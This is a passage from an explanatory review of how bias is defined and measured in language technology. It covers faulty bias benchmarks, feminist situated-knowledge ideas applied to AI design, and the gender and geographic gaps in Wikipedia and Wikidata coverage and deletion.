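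Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues trace these faults to two questions from the study of measurement in the social sciences. The first is what the benchmark is meant to measure, called the construct. The second is whether the items and scoring, called the operationalization, capture that construct. The Vince item has a clear enough construct, stereotypes about poor people, but doesn't test it. The salmon item fails on both counts.

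In a check of sampled items from each benchmark, the estimated share without faults was 6% or less for StereoSet, 3% for CrowS-Pairs, 22–38% for WinoBias and 58% for Winogender. The last two test whether a program links pronouns to jobs according to gender stereotypes. The standard was strict, and a single typing error could disqualify an item. Even if basic faults of language and consistency are ignored, the figures rise only to about 10% for StereoSet and 7% for CrowS-Pairs.

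Because so few benchmark items are sound, a better score may be only weak evidence that a model has become less biased. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 items, of which about 105 would pass the more lenient standard. If a developer changes the training data and the score falls from 60% to 55%, the model's preference has changed on a net 75 items, and all of them could be faulty. Any experiment that uses these benchmarks to judge a change to the data has this weakness. The 50% target is also questionable, because a model could reach it by insulting both groups equally often.

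### Did researchers take the advice?

Researchers have adopted the term "bias" more than they have followed a 2020 survey's advice on defining it. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading AI conferences and found no working definition of bias in 155 (82%). More than half of those 155 appeared after the 2020 survey. By the time of the review, the survey had over 1,400 citations, but only three of the reviewed papers defined bias with explicit reference to its advice. Four-fifths of the 189 papers studied gender, partly because suitable datasets already existed.

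*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) reviewed 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias and found that 75% defined it concretely, though only 45% gave clear normative reasons and 60% were vague or silent about who would be directly affected. The 75% is much higher than the 18% in Ghosh and Wilson's review, but the difference is weak evidence of progress because Bhandari's review was a small, single-author course project and the two reviews used different standards. Ghosh and Wilson didn't accept a formula as a definition, while Bhandari accepted a passage that only described comparing interview scores for British and Indian job seekers.

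Recent research uses the new terms but keeps some of the old assumptions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes representational from allocational bias but calls allocational bias a "direct consequence" of representational bias, a link that Blodgett and colleagues said researchers rarely tested. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), a review of how AI researchers use the word "bias", found that those who work on language still understand it mainly as a feature of the input data.

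The third recommendation has had the least effect in at least one area where it clearly applies. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) reviewed 91 papers and found only four that involved Black communities in working out what they needed from such systems.

Criticism of benchmarks has spread further. A university course described in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (2025) assigns both the 2020 survey and the salmon paper. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks on many subjects besides bias and found widespread doubts about whether they measure what they are meant to. It offers developers a checklist. Yet according to *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), researchers still widely use StereoSet, WinoBias and Winogender.

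### Can engineers use this?

A clear statement of harm often points to a test, which partly answers the objection that the recommendations are too hard to turn into tests. No program can compute whether a hierarchy and a language system have produced each other. But if the worry is that a filter will silence speakers of African American English, researchers can measure the share of their harmless posts that it removes. Sap and colleagues' figures of 46.3% and 9.0% measure this harm, while overall accuracy pointed the wrong way. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), including Blodgett, try to do the same for erasure, a representational harm that researchers have defined in many incompatible ways. They set out which components a researcher must specify before measuring it.

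The demand to change who holds power is different, because no score can satisfy it. A platform could still act on it by letting speakers of the dialect help decide what counts as offensive, or whether an automatic filter should remove posts at all. Blodgett and colleagues call technical fixes "necessarily" incomplete unless they dismantle the racial hierarchy behind the bias. That may be right, but no software team can meet that standard, and an incomplete fix can still keep harmless posts online.

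Engineers may also object that they have to release a product soon and need something to measure, even if it is flawed. In the salmon paper, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues take this seriously and admit that their criticism could discourage people from testing models at all. Whether a rough test is better than none depends on the decision it supports. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models. The tests could detect bias but ranked the models differently. They may be good enough to show a team that it has a problem, but a team that uses one of them to choose between two models could easily pick the more harmful one.

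Tests with matched CVs avoid much of this trouble because they measure something close to the harm, the chance of being chosen. But they cover only what their designers thought to vary. In Törnberg's experiments, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more employable than otherwise identical people with White names, and all 19 rated writers of African American English as less employable than writers of standard English. A company that tested only names would conclude that its model favoured Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see.

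## What does it mean to call data and AI situated?

Someone has to choose what a test for bias will vary, just as someone chose what to put in the training data. Many scholars describe this by calling data and AI systems situated, by which they mean that people in a particular social position produced them for a particular purpose, and that the position and the purpose shaped what those people recorded and how.

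The University of Bergen's *Situated Data Analysis*, which summarises work by Jill Walker Rettberg, a researcher there, gives the example of a selfie. The person who takes it picks an angle that friends are likely to approve of. A social network then shows it to other users to keep them on the site, where they also see advertisements. Later a company such as Clearview copies it to train face-recognition software, which the police might use to identify people at a protest. The picture stays the same, but each use is different and can hurt different people.

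Some scholars argue that because every dataset comes from somewhere, no dataset can be neutral, so "unbiased data" is the wrong goal. The two feminist thinkers they rely on most, Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding, made a more careful argument.

### Haraway and the "god trick"

Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, rejects two opposite views of science. The first is that scientists describe the world as it is, from no particular position, which she calls "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". The second is that scientific claims are only moves in a struggle for power. This second view had attracted Haraway and other feminists because it gave them a way to challenge hostile science, but she came to think it also stopped them from making true claims of their own.

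Haraway's argument starts from eyesight. A dog's eyes, an insect's eyes and a spy satellite's camera each filter what they take in, detecting some real things and missing others. A person who understands how the camera works can tell what it is likely to miss. Haraway thinks all knowledge similarly comes from a limited position, and that people can be objective only if they admit which one, because others can then question what they report. She calls a claim "irresponsible" when nobody can locate its source and hold anyone to account for it.

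Calling knowledge situated doesn't mean that all views are equally good. Haraway calls relativism the "mirror twin" of the god trick, because someone who treats all positions as equal also claims to stand nowhere in particular, and avoids comparing them. She expects people with less power to see some things better, since they have more reason to distrust claims of neutrality. But she warns against romanticising them, because their views need the same critical examination as anyone else's and belonging to a group doesn't by itself make a person see clearly.

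### Harding's "strong objectivity"

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, uses a similar idea to give advice about scientific method. She observes that when a second team repeats an experiment, it tends to expose prejudices that only the first team holds, but not those that both teams share. For the same reason, the invented company's accuracy check could not expose its managers' prejudice against women's colleges. A profession that shuts out women and Black people therefore can't rely on its usual checks to catch sexist or racist assumptions.

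Harding's remedy, which she calls strong objectivity, is for researchers to examine their own community's assumptions as critically as they examine their subject. She thinks they can do this best by starting from the lives of people whom that community has pushed to the margins. Researchers draw their questions from those lives but still have to find the answers. Her example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Men in ruling groups could regard the care of children, the sick and the home as part of nature because women did it for them. Someone who starts from the women's working day will ask why women get these tasks and how that affects the economy. Men can ask this too. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave, yet he held that slavery is easier to understand from the slave's side.

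She also denies that she is a relativist. She holds that some social positions are better places to start an inquiry than others, and that when a sexist theory and a feminist one contradict each other, they can't both be true. She does give up neutrality, since even the best research keeps some assumptions of its time. In *Strong objectivity*, Harding (1995) adds that the ideal of neutrality can itself hinder objectivity when distorting interests have shaped a project from the start.

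Her claim that marginal lives are better starting points is partly a claim about facts. She supports it by citing feminist research in biology and the social sciences, which uncovered sexist errors that supposedly neutral researchers had missed. These successes show that the method can work, but not how often it leads researchers to wrong conclusions.

### From philosophy to software

In *Situated algorithms*, Draude, Klumbyte and colleagues (2020) proposed a "sociotechnical systemic approach to bias", which treats people and institutions, as well as software, as part of the system under study. Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) extended this approach in *Explaining the ghosts* to how developers explain an AI system's decisions. They want such explanations to cover the often badly paid workers who label the data and maintain the system. For the toxicity classifier that flagged African American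 English, such an explanation would describe the mostly white workers who labelled the tweets and the instructions they followed, as well as the words that raised a tweet's score.

The same three researchers describe a series of design workshops held in 2021 in *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023). Participants worked with one feminist concept a day while they designed an imaginary machine learning system:

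- In "situating", they asked which communities they felt accountable to.
- In "diffraction", a term borrowed from the physics of waves, they examined how the system and its surroundings affect each other, including institutions and cultural norms.
- In "figuration", they used a symbolic figure, such as Haraway's cyborg, to bring out hidden assumptions about people and machines.
- In "critical fabulation", they wrote stories from viewpoints missing from the record, as the historian Saidiya Hartman does for enslaved people.

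Klumbytė and colleagues report that the discussions moved from fairness towards justice. Since the systems were imaginary, the workshops can't show whether designers who think this way build software that treats people better.

In *Situated Data, Situated Systems*, Havens, Terras and colleagues (2020) offer a more definite procedure for research on language technology, with three parts that researchers carry out in parallel. Others, including Blodgett and colleagues, had already urged researchers to involve affected communities but had not explained how to decide whom to involve.

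One part is to work out who holds power. The researcher lists five groups: the researchers themselves, the people who produced the text, the institution that provides it, the people it describes and the people who use it. The researcher notes which groups dominate in that setting, then studies the setting with members of all five, beginning with the least powerful. Together they ask who or what the research includes and leaves out, what it will count as knowledge, and who could gain power from it. If members of a group can't take part, the researcher writes a "data biography", which records who collected the data, where, when, how and why.

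Another part is to define the type of bias under study and explain how it relates to other types. For the remaining, technical part, researchers report the known biases of any algorithm they use, how they trained it and what they told the people who labelled the data. Much of this goes into a "data statement", from which later users can learn where a dataset came from and what it may be unsuitable for.

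Havens and colleagues tried the procedure on the online catalogue of the University of Edinburgh's archive, which uses a standard list of subject headings that classifies people who aren't heterosexual as "deviations". They extracted about a million words of description from 1,231 collections and planned to label gender stereotypes in them, then train a program to find more. When they published, they had held a group discussion with archive staff but had not begun the labelling. The staff already wanted to change the descriptions, and many of the people described had died long ago and could not take part. The case shows that researchers can follow the steps, but it does not yet show that the steps produce a better program.

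In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) covers the whole life of an AI system in three stages. In "Equity Archaeology", developers examine whose knowledge has shaped the data and the goals. In "Co-Creating Meaning", the people affected help define the problem and decide what counts as success. "Ongoing Accountability" continues after release, for example through a community board that can trigger a redesign.

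One of Lockwood's examples is software that forecasts outbreaks of dengue fever from hospital and laboratory reports. Under her framework, developers would ask why they had ignored social media, where signs of an outbreak can appear earlier. They would work with health workers and community groups to tell rumours from real warnings, then compare the forecasts with what happened. Lockwood offers this as an illustration and leaves it to future research to test whether the framework improves results.

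### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) reach similar conclusions from inside computer science in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Programmers learn to use abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court, and that a programmer who looks for it in one component will fall into one of five traps. Their main example is software that American judges use before trial to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court hearing if released.

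The framing trap is leaving out a part of the system that affects whether the result is fair. Suppose the software recommends jail for 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white ones. The judge follows every jail recommendation for Black defendants but overrules half of those for white defendants. The court then jails 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 15 of every 100 white ones, although the software recommended jail at the same rate for both groups.

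Developers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a solution in a setting it doesn't suit. When an employer's screening program wrongly lets someone through, the employer wastes an hour on an interview. If a court uses a program with the same balance of errors, the equivalent mistake keeps someone in jail. Even two courts may need different software, because local concerns about fairness differ.

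The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for poor work usually does not. The outcome is the same, so a formula that uses only outcomes gives the same result for both.

New software also changes how people behave. Overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference. At sentencing, a score for how dangerous a defendant is may lead them to give more weight to preventing new crimes and less to rehabilitation, which has no score.

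The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. If defendants miss hearings because they are poor, the court might achieve more by paying their bus fares than by predicting who will miss one.

Fixing only the data can't avoid these traps, because the judge and the purpose of the software stay the same. Rejecting the software doesn't guarantee fairness either. Selbst and colleagues accept that judges and probation officers were open to bias before they used it.

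### Working with communities

In *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*, Katell and colleagues (2020) worked with community organisations on ways to hold algorithmic systems to account. They argued that developing these methods with communities would make them more likely to fit local problems and shift power towards the people most affected.

The project led to three conclusions. Many useful measures were not technical. The organisations got the most value from materials written for their own area, even if those were hard to reuse elsewhere. And describing the harm as "bias" made more accurate data seem like the solution, which could distract people from asking whether anyone should use the technology. For example, someone who hears that a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with Black faces may ask for more photographs of Black people when the real objection is to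 the surveillance.

The researchers drew these lessons from their own experience. The lessons concern which measures seemed useful and how people framed the problem, so we can't tell from them whether any system treated people better afterwards, or how much improvement would have happened without the community's involvement.

### Is "unbiased data" the wrong goal?

Havens and colleagues make the strong argument most openly. All language, they reason, records someone's interpretation from a particular time, place and worldview, so all language is biased and nobody can eliminate the bias. They suggest making it visible as another option. (Their conclusion nevertheless asks researchers to put "eliminating bias" at the centre of their work.)

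The word "biased" has two senses in this argument. Havens and colleagues define biased language as language that creates or reinforces unequal power and so harms people. A catalogue entry that gives a letter's date and page count is also written by a particular archivist for a particular purpose, but it harms nobody. A text can therefore have a standpoint without being biased by their definition.

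A record can reflect a standpoint and still be true. The sales company chose which facts about its staff to record, and another company might have chosen differently. But a mark that a clerk mistyped is wrong whoever reads the file. Lockwood herself cites diagnostic tools that misdiagnosed women with liver disease twice as often as men, and blames training data that came mostly from men. Whether a woman has liver disease doesn't depend on who is asking, and more records of women might well reduce the errors.

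A dataset is always made from some point of view, so it can't be neutral in that sense, but it can be free of a particular fault for a particular use. A claim that a dataset is unbiased therefore needs to name the fault and the use. Webster and colleagues, for example, built a collection of sentences with ambiguous pronouns to give language programs an unbiased source. Havens and colleagues object that it assumes there are only two genders. Its makers could balance "he" and "she" perfectly and still leave out everyone outside those two genders. Nobody would notice the omission by counting the two words; they would have to ask a different question, as Harding recommends.

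Critics can object that if all data are biased, the word "biased" no longer separates the prejudiced records at St George's from corrected ones, and it applies equally to the research of those who make the argument. Harding accepts the second point and expects better theories to replace hers. She replies that all positions limit what people can see, but some limit it more than others. That answers the objection as long as people can test rival claims against evidence.

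Lockwood is more open to the charge of relativism, because she writes that "reality is not singular or fixed" and that the goal is not to choose a correct worldview. Harding could not accept this view, and Lockwood's proposals don't depend on it. The developers of a health system can record that a community distrusts doctors, and find out why, without accepting everything its members believe about medicine. Developers can also check dengue forecasts only if there is a single reality in which an outbreak either happened or didn't.

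It is also unclear how much of the setting to study. A hiring model depends on managers, schools, housing and the law, and no team can study all of them. Selbst and colleagues admit that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They advise developers to include at least one social element alongside the technical ones, and to state which parts of the system a promise of fairness covers. This is only a minimum, but it would have been enough to include the judge who overruled half the recommendations. They also say that when the stakes are high and too little is known about the setting, developers should study what might happen before they introduce the software. A team can reasonably stop when learning more would not change whether or how it uses the system.

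The objection that participation can be token is the hardest to answer, because scholars who recommend participation share the worry. Lockwood warns that organisations may include people for the sake of appearances. The Social Science Research Council's *interrogative reasoning and the problem with the human in the loop* points out that an institution can ignore a harm even when a community describes it clearly. It calls for communities to have the right to interrupt a system before the harm spreads. This suggests judging participation by whether participants can stop or change anything. Lockwood's community board would pass that test, but a group discussion that only informs the researchers would not. Such a board needs money and staff for years, however, and Lockwood concedes that organisations with few resources may struggle to provide them.

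## How unequal are Wikipedia and Wikidata, and can editing close the gaps?

Wikipedia and Wikidata are knowledge platforms, websites where many people compile information for public use. Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that volunteers write, and Wikidata is its sister database, which stores facts about people, places and things in a form that computers can read. Almost anyone can edit them, while few employers or archives let the public change their records. But both describe some groups far more fully than others, and AI systems learn from both.

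### What Wikidata records and leaves out

*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) analyses data downloaded on 6 August 2026 from the entries for 6,505,428 people. Many entries are nearly empty, so each result describes only the people whose entries include the relevant detail.

| Detail | People with a usable entry | Result among those entries |
|---|---|---|
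| Sex or gender | 80.28% | 28.71% women |
| Citizenship | 38.26% | About 53% of statements name a country in Western Europe or North America, which have 14% of the world's population |
| Birthplace | 28.33% | 2.48% rural, against a world baseline of 27.4% |
| Ethnic group | 1.20% | Too few entries to judge |
| Sexual orientation | 0.23% | 75.5% not heterosexual |

The last row shows how misleading incomplete data can be. Editors tend to record a person's orientation when it differs from what they assume by default, so the figure of three-quarters overstates how many people in the database are gay, bisexual or asexual.

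The gender figure is more reliable. One person in five has no stated gender, so the women Kronk could count are about 23% of everyone in the database. Even if everyone without a stated gender were a woman, women would still make up less than 43%.

The rural figure is much less certain. Kronk couldn't classify the birthplaces of another 508,270 people, often because the place has no coordinates, and villages probably lack coordinates more often than cities do. If all those birthplaces were rural, the rural share would be 23.6%. Kronk also used a single modern map for births in every century, so a village that has since grown into a town counts as urban.

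The citizenship figures are far out of proportion to population. Norway accounts for 3.39% of the statements and Indonesia for 4.07%, although Indonesia has about fifty times as many people. Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Understanding Structured Knowledge Production*, compared Germany and Vietnam, which have similar populations. Wikidata had entries for 290,750 German citizens and 4,744 Vietnamese citizens. The German entries averaged 21 facts each and the Vietnamese entries 13.

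Wikipedia has a similar gender gap. In June 2024, 19.8% of the English edition's 2,006,964 biographies were about women, according to Martel and Villeneuve's *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources*. Women made up 20.9% of the people in Wikidata that month and about 23% in Kronk's data two years later, so the gap in Wikidata seems to be closing slowly.

### Careers, the press and notability

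Part of the gender gap predates Wikipedia and Wikidata. Kronk found that women were 11.2% of the physicists in Wikidata and 0.00% of the Catholic priests, which is accurate because the Church does not ordain women. Huq and Ciampaglia (2024), in *Survival of the Notable*, studied nearly two million biographies from English Wikipedia, including deleted ones. Women were 12% of the subjects born before 1907 and 25% of those still alive. Much of that difference probably comes from the careers open to women at the time.

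The press then decides whose careers to write about, which affects who qualifies for a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia requires its subjects to be notable, and a person normally meets this test if several reliable, independent published sources have covered them in some depth.

Suppose a profession has 500 men and 500 women who are equally accomplished. The press has covered 200 of the men and 120 of the women. Wikipedia's editors treat men and women with press coverage equally, and so far they have written articles about half of each group.

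| | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accomplished | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Covered by the press | 200 | 120 | 37.5% |
| Given an article | 100 | 60 | 37.5% |

Women end up with 37.5% of the articles although no editor has favoured a man. The editors have applied their rule consistently to unequal evidence, much as a learning algorithm reproduces the bias in its labels. Unequal careers widen the gap. If only 250 women had been able to enter the profession, and the press had covered the same proportion of them, the editors would have written 30 articles about women and 100 about men. Women would then be a third of the accomplished people but the subjects of only 23% of the articles.

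Not having a Wikipedia page can make it harder for an economist to qualify for one. In a study of how Wikipedia covers economists, Venus used the gradual introduction of a translation tool to predict which researchers would get a page, and found that having one increased their mentions in the news. Editors look for this kind of evidence when they judge whether someone is notable enough for a page.

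Geography and language create gaps in the same way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *WikiGap* that the demand for verifiable claims favours sources in English and puts knowledge from other places at a disadvantage. Editors of smaller editions often consult the English one to decide what belongs in their own. English Wikipedia lacks many facts found in other editions, though readers tend to assume it includes them all.

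### Who edits

Women are about 13% of Wikipedia's editors across its language editions, and people of other genders about 4%, according to a 2023 Wikimedia Foundation survey that Martel and Villeneuve cite. The foundation, which hosts Wikipedia and Wikidata, had aimed for 25% women by 2015. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)*, by foundation researchers (Redi, Gerlach and colleagues, 2020), describes how such a gap builds up. To contribute, people must be online, have heard of the site, have visited it and know that they can edit it. Some groups drop out more than others at each step. About 75% of readers are men, and the imbalance is larger among editors.

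The make-up of this group affects whom the articles are about. In *Visibility layers*, Beytía and Wagner (2022) review research on the gender gap and cite evidence that editors write proportionally more about people of their own gender. In the example, suppose this led editors to write up half of the men the press had covered but only a third of the women. There would be 100 articles about men and 40 about women, so women's share would fall from 37.5% of the people in the press to 28.6% of those with articles. This could happen without editors holding a low opinion of women, if they simply write about what interests them.

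A few people can have an outsized influence on Wikidata because they run bots, programs that import or change thousands of entries at a time. Ma and Zhang found that bots had edited the average German entry 36 times and the average Vietnamese one 16 times. The gap was smaller for edits by people, at 38 and 28. Among Wikidata editors who listed their languages, 3,419 said they were proficient in German and 90 in Vietnamese. Importing a German database widens the gap even if the programmer has no view about Vietnam.

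### Does deletion remove women?

Editors can nominate an article for deletion if they doubt that its subject is notable. Other volunteers then discuss it for about a week, and an administrator decides whether to keep it, delete it, merge it into another article or redirect readers to one.

*Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) examined 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. Women were the subjects of more than 25% of the nominated biographies but fewer than 19% of all biographies. Editors decided to keep about 25% of the women's articles and 17% of the men's. Tripodi concludes that editors misjudge notable women as not meriting an article more often than they misjudge notable men.

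One of her cases is Lois K. Alexander Lane, who founded two museums devoted to Black fashion. Volunteers wrote Lane's biography eight years after her death and cited seven independent sources, including *The Washington Post* and the Smithsonian. Another editor moved it out of the main encyclopedia because Lane had "not yet" been shown to be notable. Lane had enough press coverage to meet the sourcing rule, but the editor applied it badly.

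Huq and Ciampaglia's larger study, which covers 2001 to 2023, points in the same direction. They used survival analysis, which doctors use to compare how long patients live, to measure how long each biography lasted before someone nominated it for deletion. An article about a woman was 26% more likely to be nominated than an article of the same age about a man, after adjusting for when the article first appeared and whether its subject was living, recently dead or historical. Of the nominated articles, 45.9% of those about women and 52.4% of those about men were deleted.

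These results fit Tripodi's explanation, but they don't prove it. Huq and Ciampaglia did not adjust for the quality of the articles, and a short, new biography may attract more challenges whoever it is about. The higher survival rate may also be partly due to organised efforts to save articles. Women in Red, a group of editors who write biographies of women, uses a bot that alerts its members when someone nominates one of their articles for deletion, so they can improve it in time.

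Other researchers have found no bias in deletion. Beytía and Wagner cite two such studies and conclude that the gender gap arises mainly when editors choose whom to write about. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because biographies of women are nominated for deletion more often but also rescued more often, and the two effects partly cancel out. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, editors deleted 2.4% of biographies of women and 2.0% of biographies of men after deletion discussions. Restoring all of these articles would raise women's share of biographies by less than 0.1 percentage points.

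The true effect may be larger, since the data leave out many deleted articles and all "speedy" deletions, which need no discussion. Tripodi recounts that in 2014 an editor marked a new article about the physicist Donna Strickland for speedy deletion within six minutes, and it was soon deleted. She still had no page when she won a Nobel Prize in 2018. Averages can also hide worse treatment of particular groups. In a study of academics by Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi, summarised in CITAP's *“Too Soon” to Count?*, a strong online presence predicted whether a white man's page would survive, but women and people of colour were more likely to lose theirs even with an equal or greater presence.

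Huq and Ciampaglia also looked at articles that editors merged or redirected. The information in these articles may survive, but their subjects no longer have articles of their own. About 20% of those about women ended up in a man's biography, while fewer than 2% of those about men ended up in a woman's.

### The wording and the links

Women who have Wikipedia articles are often written about differently from men. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (Wagner, Garcia and colleagues, 2015) compared biographies in six language editions. Articles about women emphasized the subject's gender more and said much more about romantic relationships and family. They also linked to articles about men more than men's articles linked to women, even after allowing for the larger number of men.

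*Traces of Unequal Entry Requirement for Illustrious People on Wikipedia* (Krivaa and Coscia, 2024) found a similar pattern among 9,540 people born between 1750 and 1950. The average woman's article contained 18.9 links to others in the group and received 17.0, while the average man's contained 20.3 and received 20.6. When Krivaa and Coscia checked a few women's pages by hand, they found that these pages tended to link to older pages about men, which were less likely to link back. Someone who writes a new article about a woman naturally mentions her famous colleagues, but doesn't have to add her to their articles.

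Some differences favour women. According to Beytía and Wagner, women's biographies tend to be longer, and in the ten most widely spoken languages they have fewer pictures but of better quality on average. One study of chief executives found that articles about women cited more sources and a wider range of them. This could be because editors take particular care over articles about women, or because only the most prominent women get one.

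### Does Wikipedia set a higher bar for women?

Wagner and colleagues took three lists of notable people and checked what proportion of the men and of the women had a Wikipedia article. In all six editions, women were about as likely as men to have one, or slightly more likely, which seems to contradict later claims that women must be more notable than men to get an article.

The result depends on the quality of the lists. One of them, Pantheon, contained only people who already had articles in more than 25 languages, so it excluded any woman whom Wikipedia had left out. Another, Freebase, drew partly on Wikipedia. The third came from a book about great achievements in the arts and sciences, and only 88 of its 4,002 people with articles were women. If a list includes only very famous women but also some less famous men, women will appear well covered even when editors are stricter with them.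 Wagner and colleagues acknowledged this problem and hoped that using three lists with little overlap would reduce it, but all three could easily share the same fault.

Krivaa and Coscia examined people who already had Wikipedia biographies to see whether women had faced a higher bar for inclusion. They counted how often each biography named each of the other people it linked to, and treated repeated mentions as a sign of a strong connection. Then they gradually removed the weaker connections. At the strictest threshold, 52% of the women still had at least one connection, compared with 40% of the men. They infer that a woman needs stronger ties to other notable people than a man does to get an article.

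That is plausible, but the wording of the articles could produce some of the same effect. A biography that repeatedly mentions a woman's husband will show a strong connection to him whether or not she had to meet a higher standard. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the links between two women were the strongest of all.

Counting the language editions that cover each person also gives mixed evidence. Beytía and Wagner cite a study of English Wikipedia in which women had articles in slightly more languages than men, even after allowing for occupation and year of birth. This would make sense if only the more prominent women had articles there. But across all editions, men had articles in an average of 1.87 languages and women in 1.46.

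Comparing Wikipedia's coverage with a whole profession avoids relying on someone else's list of famous people. One study of American sociologists, also cited in Beytía and Wagner's review, found that men were twice as likely as women to have a Wikipedia article. This is strong evidence of unequal coverage, but on its own it doesn't show whether editors, the press or unequal careers caused the gap.

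### Which baseline is right?

In the invented profession, 20% of the accomplished men and 12% of the accomplished women have Wikipedia articles. Among those with press coverage, half of the men and half of the women have one. Wikipedia is therefore unequal relative to accomplishment but not relative to press coverage.

Comparing Wikipedia with published sources is the right way to judge its editors, since they can't be blamed for coverage that doesn't exist. Readers who want to know how far to trust Wikipedia as a picture of a profession need to compare it with the people who work in that profession. The population is the right baseline for measuring the combined effect of every cause, from schooling to article deletion, and Kronk uses it that way. But it is a poor target for articles about the past, because even perfect editors could not make women half of the recorded generals of the nineteenth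 century.

Martel and Villeneuve compared 80 biographical reference works and found that women had 14% of the entries on average and 11% in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Women's share in English Wikipedia is higher, at 19.8%. But beating those works is a low standard, because most of them drew on the same unequal careers and records, and many are much older.

### What campaigns have changed

Women in Red began in 2015 and takes its name from the red links that mark missing Wikipedia articles. Huq and Ciampaglia report that women's share of English biographies has risen from 15% to 19% since then. Not all of that rise is due to the group, because other campaigns and individual editors also contributed.

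Narrower studies provide better evidence. Venus found that the gender gap in the coverage of economists closed because editors affiliated with equality initiatives contributed much more. Other editors favoured men in the 2000s but have chosen economists without regard to gender since 2011. Neutral editing alone would not have closed the gap, because the surplus of men from the earlier years would have remained.

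Wikipedia's editors also make a special effort to add women every March. Krivaa and Coscia found that the difference between women and men at their strictest setting was 5.5 percentage points for pages created in March and 12.3 points for pages created in the rest of the year. The difference disappeared for pages created after 2019. They warn against reading too much into this, since editors may have run out of men from that period to add.

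Women's share of biographies rises slowly because so many articles about men already exist. If half of all new biographies were about women, editors would have to write roughly a million more biographies before women's share reached 30%. At an event Tripodi observed, new volunteers who had hoped to add articles about hundreds of women spent all day writing part of one.

Such events have done less to change who edits. The newcomers Tripodi interviewed enjoyed the day but did not expect to continue alone, and only one remembered her login details a few days later. Experienced editors had to watch the new articles in case someone nominated them for deletion. Many avoided the deletion discussions, which some described as among the most sexist parts of the site.

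New articles also have to reach readers. *Gender Divide in Wikipedia* (Langrock and González-Bailón, 2022) used more than 11,000 articles to assess two feminist campaigns. Penn Today identifies the campaigns as Art+Feminism, which adds material about women and non-binary artists, and 500 Women Scientists. Content about women remains harder to find because of structural biases, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia’s Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*. Readers can easily miss a biography that few other pages link to. Campaigns could probably gain a lot by adding links from existing articles, which takes minutes and needs no new research.

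Editors can fix some other gaps without waiting for the press. Kronk recommends adding coordinates for villages, and descriptions in languages such as Hindi and Swahili. Only 8.4% of the people in Wikidata have a description in Hindi, and 1.8% have one in Swahili. Ma and Zhang want the people who run bots to import from a wider range of sources. Wang and colleagues built a tool that shows readers of an English article facts that are missing from it but appear in the French, Russian and Chinese versions. In a test with 21 people, the tool helped them answer questions faster and more accurately.

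While the notability rule stays as it is, editing campaigns can only add people whom published sources have covered. In the invented profession, the press has covered 200 men and 120 women. If only half of those men had articles, editors could reach parity by writing articles about 100 of the women. But if they later wrote articles about everyone the press has covered, women's share would fall from 50% to 37.5%.

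### Should an encyclopedia simply follow its sources?

Many people would say this limit is proper. Martel and Villeneuve describe the view of Pierre-Yves Beaudouin, a former administrator of Wikimédia France, that social inequalities shape every reference work, including Wikipedia. On this view, it is up to universities, newspapers and employers to treat women better, and the encyclopedia will reflect the change. The sourcing rule also helps volunteers handle the many people who want an article about themselves. Without independent sources, volunteers would struggle to tell a neglected scientist from a skilled self-promoter.

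Ford and Wajcman (2016), in *‘Anyone can edit’, not everyone does*, argue that Wikipedia's rules and infrastructure contribute to its gender gap. Its founders built on the Western encyclopedia and the free software movement. From encyclopedias, Wikipedia inherited ideas about what counts as knowledge and who counts as an expert, which people formed when women had little chance to define knowledge or be recognised as experts. From free software, it inherited tools and habits that reward technical skill and a taste for argument. Ford and Wajcman think this inheritance explains why a site open to everyone attracts so few women, and they criticise research that attributes the gap to women's lack of confidence.

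Ford and Wajcman compare campaigns to add missing women to Wikipedia with the efforts of feminist historians in the 1970s and 1980s to recover forgotten women scientists. Those historians corrected the record, but later feminists, including Harding, questioned how science itself worked. Ford and Wajcman want similar scrutiny of how Wikipedia works, and argue that only greater diversity among the people who design its code and policies can remove the less visible sources of bias.

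Ford and Wajcman's argument is convincing about participation, because a rule can be the same for everyone and still be much easier for some people to use. Their case rests on feminist theory and long observation of Wikipedia. They did not measure how much of the gap in the articles comes from the rules, so that share is harder to judge. Lane's biography met the sourcing rule, so changing the rule would not have helped her, but an editor who searched for her name would have found plenty of evidence.

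The rule matters most for the 380 accomplished women in the example whom the press never covered. Editors could document some of them by searching archives, as one of Tripodi's interviewees did when she found old newspaper reports about a woman who had pioneered radio. For the others, Wikipedia would have to accept different evidence, such as recorded interviews or an employer's files. A more diverse group of policymakers might well accept such evidence, but they would still need a way to check what a person or an employer said when no independent source had covered it.

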